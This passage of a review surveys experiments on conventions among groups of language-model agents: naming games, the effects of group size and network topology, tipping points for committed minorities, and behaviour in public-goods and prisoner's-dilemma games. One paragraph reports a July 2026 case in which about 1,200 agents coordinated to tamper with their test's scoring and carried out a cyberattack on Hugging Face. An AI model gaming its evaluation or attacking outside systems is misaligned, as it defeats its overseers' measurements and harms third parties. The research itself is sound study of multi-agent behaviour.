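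As groups grew, one word in a pair won more often, until it won every run in which the group agreed. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% across four increasing group sizes. The outcome was predictable for some pairs even in groups of two, but for others it still depended on chance among thousands of agents.

The reason is that random variation averages out in large groups. Suppose that each agent independently picks M 56% of the time, as the Llama agents did at their third meeting. M then has an outright majority about two times in three in a group of 24, and almost always in a group of 1,000. Small groups can still settle on either option because a few early chance choices may outweigh the bias.

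Group size can reverse the result. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The result also varies by model. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" over "his", while groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his", although the agents hardly differed when tested alone.

The norms in this game are only words, and it makes no difference to any agent which word the group adopts. But the finding suggests that repeating an experiment with larger groups of identical agents may make a norm look inevitable when it only reflects one model's tendencies. The finding is also consistent with the orchard results, where the same few norms kept emerging in different runs.

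### Who talks to whom, and how much they remember

Most of these simulations let any agent meet any other, which is rarely how groups work. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) gave each of 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash three fixed neighbours and a memory of two, five or ten meetings. A longer memory made the group settle more slowly in networks where everyone was a few steps from everyone else. In networks with tighter clusters, it made the group settle faster, but on several conventions at once. Agents that remembered more had more reason to stick with what worked among their neighbours.

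Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two explanations of how the agents chose. One was that they repeated whatever had earned them the most. The other was that they predicted their partner's next choice from partners' recent choices and matched it. The second explanation described their choices well. In this respect language models resemble the orchard's agents, which also act on beliefs about others instead of learning from rewards alone, although predicting a partner's next letter does not require believing that a rule exists.

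Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated much larger networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. When each agent had only four neighbours, agreement could take up to 12 times as long as when any two agents could meet. Nearly all of these groups eventually agreed, whereas Centola and Baronchelli's players with four partners never did. This difference is less striking because the people stopped after 25 rounds, while the simulations could run for 100,000, and because the agents had only two words to choose from.

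In practice, language-model agents can usually also send messages. Passaro and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organised joint projects to tamper with the scoring of the test they were working on, and these projects led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Groups of agents can evidently coordinate on aims that nobody set them, but these agents could talk, so the case does not test whether agents can learn rules by silent observation.

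### Overturning a convention

Once a group has agreed on a name, each member does best to go along with the rest. A committed minority, whose members always use a different name, can still switch the group to that name if the minority is large enough. The smallest share that succeeds is the critical mass, or tipping point. In a 2018 experiment by Centola and colleagues, human groups tipped when the minority made up between 21% and 25% of the players.

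A simple rule shows why there is a threshold. In a large group following this rule, ordinary members would use whichever of two names most of their last five partners used. If 15% of the group is committed to the new name, an ordinary member will occasionally meet three such partners in five and switch. Each switch makes others more likely, but the process stalls when the new name accounts for about a fifth of all choices. If 20% is committed, switching continues until the whole group uses the new name. The tipping point under this rule is about 17%.

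Tipping points vary widely between language models. Ashery and colleagues found that committed agents making up 2% of a group were enough to overturn one convention among Llama 3 agents, while Llama 2 agents needed as much as 67%. It took a larger number of committed agents to overturn a convention when its letter was one the group would have preferred anyway.

Bin Tareaf estimated a critical mass for seven models, and none of the estimates fell within the human range. Two models tipped at 20% and five at 30% or 40%. In two other models, even a minority of 40% never succeeded. The estimates are coarse because each is the smallest of a few tested shares at which at least half of the runs tipped. A model listed at 30% may therefore have a true threshold below that. Even so, the results are evidence against treating these agents as stand-ins for people.

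Position matters as much as numbers. Passaro and colleagues simulated networks in which a few agents, the hubs, had many more connections than the rest, and placed the committed agents in different parts of them:

| Where the committed agents are | Median share needed to tip the group |
|---|---|
| At the hubs | 3% |
| At random | 16% |
| Among the least connected agents | 35% |

A committed hub meets many more agents in the same time, so it appears in many more memories. This may be a practical weakness, since Passaro and colleagues note that some agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have far more contacts than others.

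A tipping point also depends on how long one waits. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) uses simple programs rather than language models. Ordinary agents adopt whatever is most common around them, and committed agents move between neighbourhoods. In most settings, the committed minority eventually converted everyone, so its size mainly affected how long this took. Most of the thresholds that Ashery and colleagues report are for groups that had 30 rounds to change.

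The orchard's norms should be harder to overturn, because its agents never forget. With the numbers from the forbidden-apple example, an established norm fades only if nearly half of the choices an agent sees are violations. But an agent that starts taking forbidden apples profits at once, which would make the norm easier to overturn. The naming game offers no such gain, since a player who holds out for a different name loses points until the others adopt it.

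### Language models in social dilemmas

Testing the harder half of the problem requires a game in which following a rule leaves a player worse off. Bin Tareaf's benchmark includes one that is nearly identical to the game students played without punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. In the benchmark's round figures for people, players contribute about half of their points at the start and about 15% by the end.

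| Group | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 15% | 0% |

Eight of the 11 models with complete results started close to the human figure, but none finished close to it. Of the 11, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three did not change, and only Qwen3-32B contributed less. By contrast, contributions from a simple program that contributes as long as others do fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do.

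Most of these groups therefore kept up costly cooperation without any sanctions, which Fehr and Gächter's students could not do. This does not show that the agents had formed a norm of contributing, because the experiment did not measure what they believed about one another or about any rule. Developers train language models to be helpful, so the agents may have arrived with a strong habit of cooperating instead of learning it from the group. In terms of the orchard example, the developers may have supplied the motive, much as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did when they set a violation cost.

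Some agents may not have been responding to the incentives at all. Qwen3-8B always contributed everything. In another game, where responders had to accept or reject a share of 100 points, it was willing to accept 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Only one of the 12 models, the one trained to reason, set its minimum acceptable offer where the payoffs required.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives further reason for doubt. Over ten rounds, nine models cooperated more than 80% of the time and two hardly ever did, while human averages lie between 20% and 50%. Small changes had large effects:

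- When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, cooperation by Qwen3-14B fell by 58 percentage points.
- An instruction to reason step by step lowered cooperation by Qwen3-8B by 99 points.
- A self-interested character removed cooperation entirely in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B.

Respect for a norm should not depend on the order of a list. The effect of giving an agent a selfish character is easier to understand and matters more in practice. An owner who wants an agent to free ride may only have to write a sentence telling it to, which is even easier than setting a violation cost to zero.

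There is also a clear case of a model following a remembered pattern. People often defect in the last round of a repeated dilemma, when nobody can respond any more. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the better choice, even in the last round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds for no gain. Barrie and Törnberg's objection is therefore stronger here than in the naming game, where knowing how earlier experiments turned out doesn't help a player.

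Punishment did not have its usual effect on these agents either. When Bin Tareaf let them spend points to punish one another, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared. The more points a model's agents spent on punishment, the more their contributions tended to fall.

Another way to try to sustain cooperation without sanctions is to give agents fixed neighbours. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (2025) reports that this is not enough to make cooperation stable.

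The models in these studies are all small or old by late-2026 standards, and a more capable model might find better reasons to cooperate or exploit the others more skilfully. To test Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's idea more closely, researchers could put several different models in an orchard-like world, tell them nothing about its rules and give some of them selfish instructions. They could then record whether the agents give up more as they become surer that the others share a rule.
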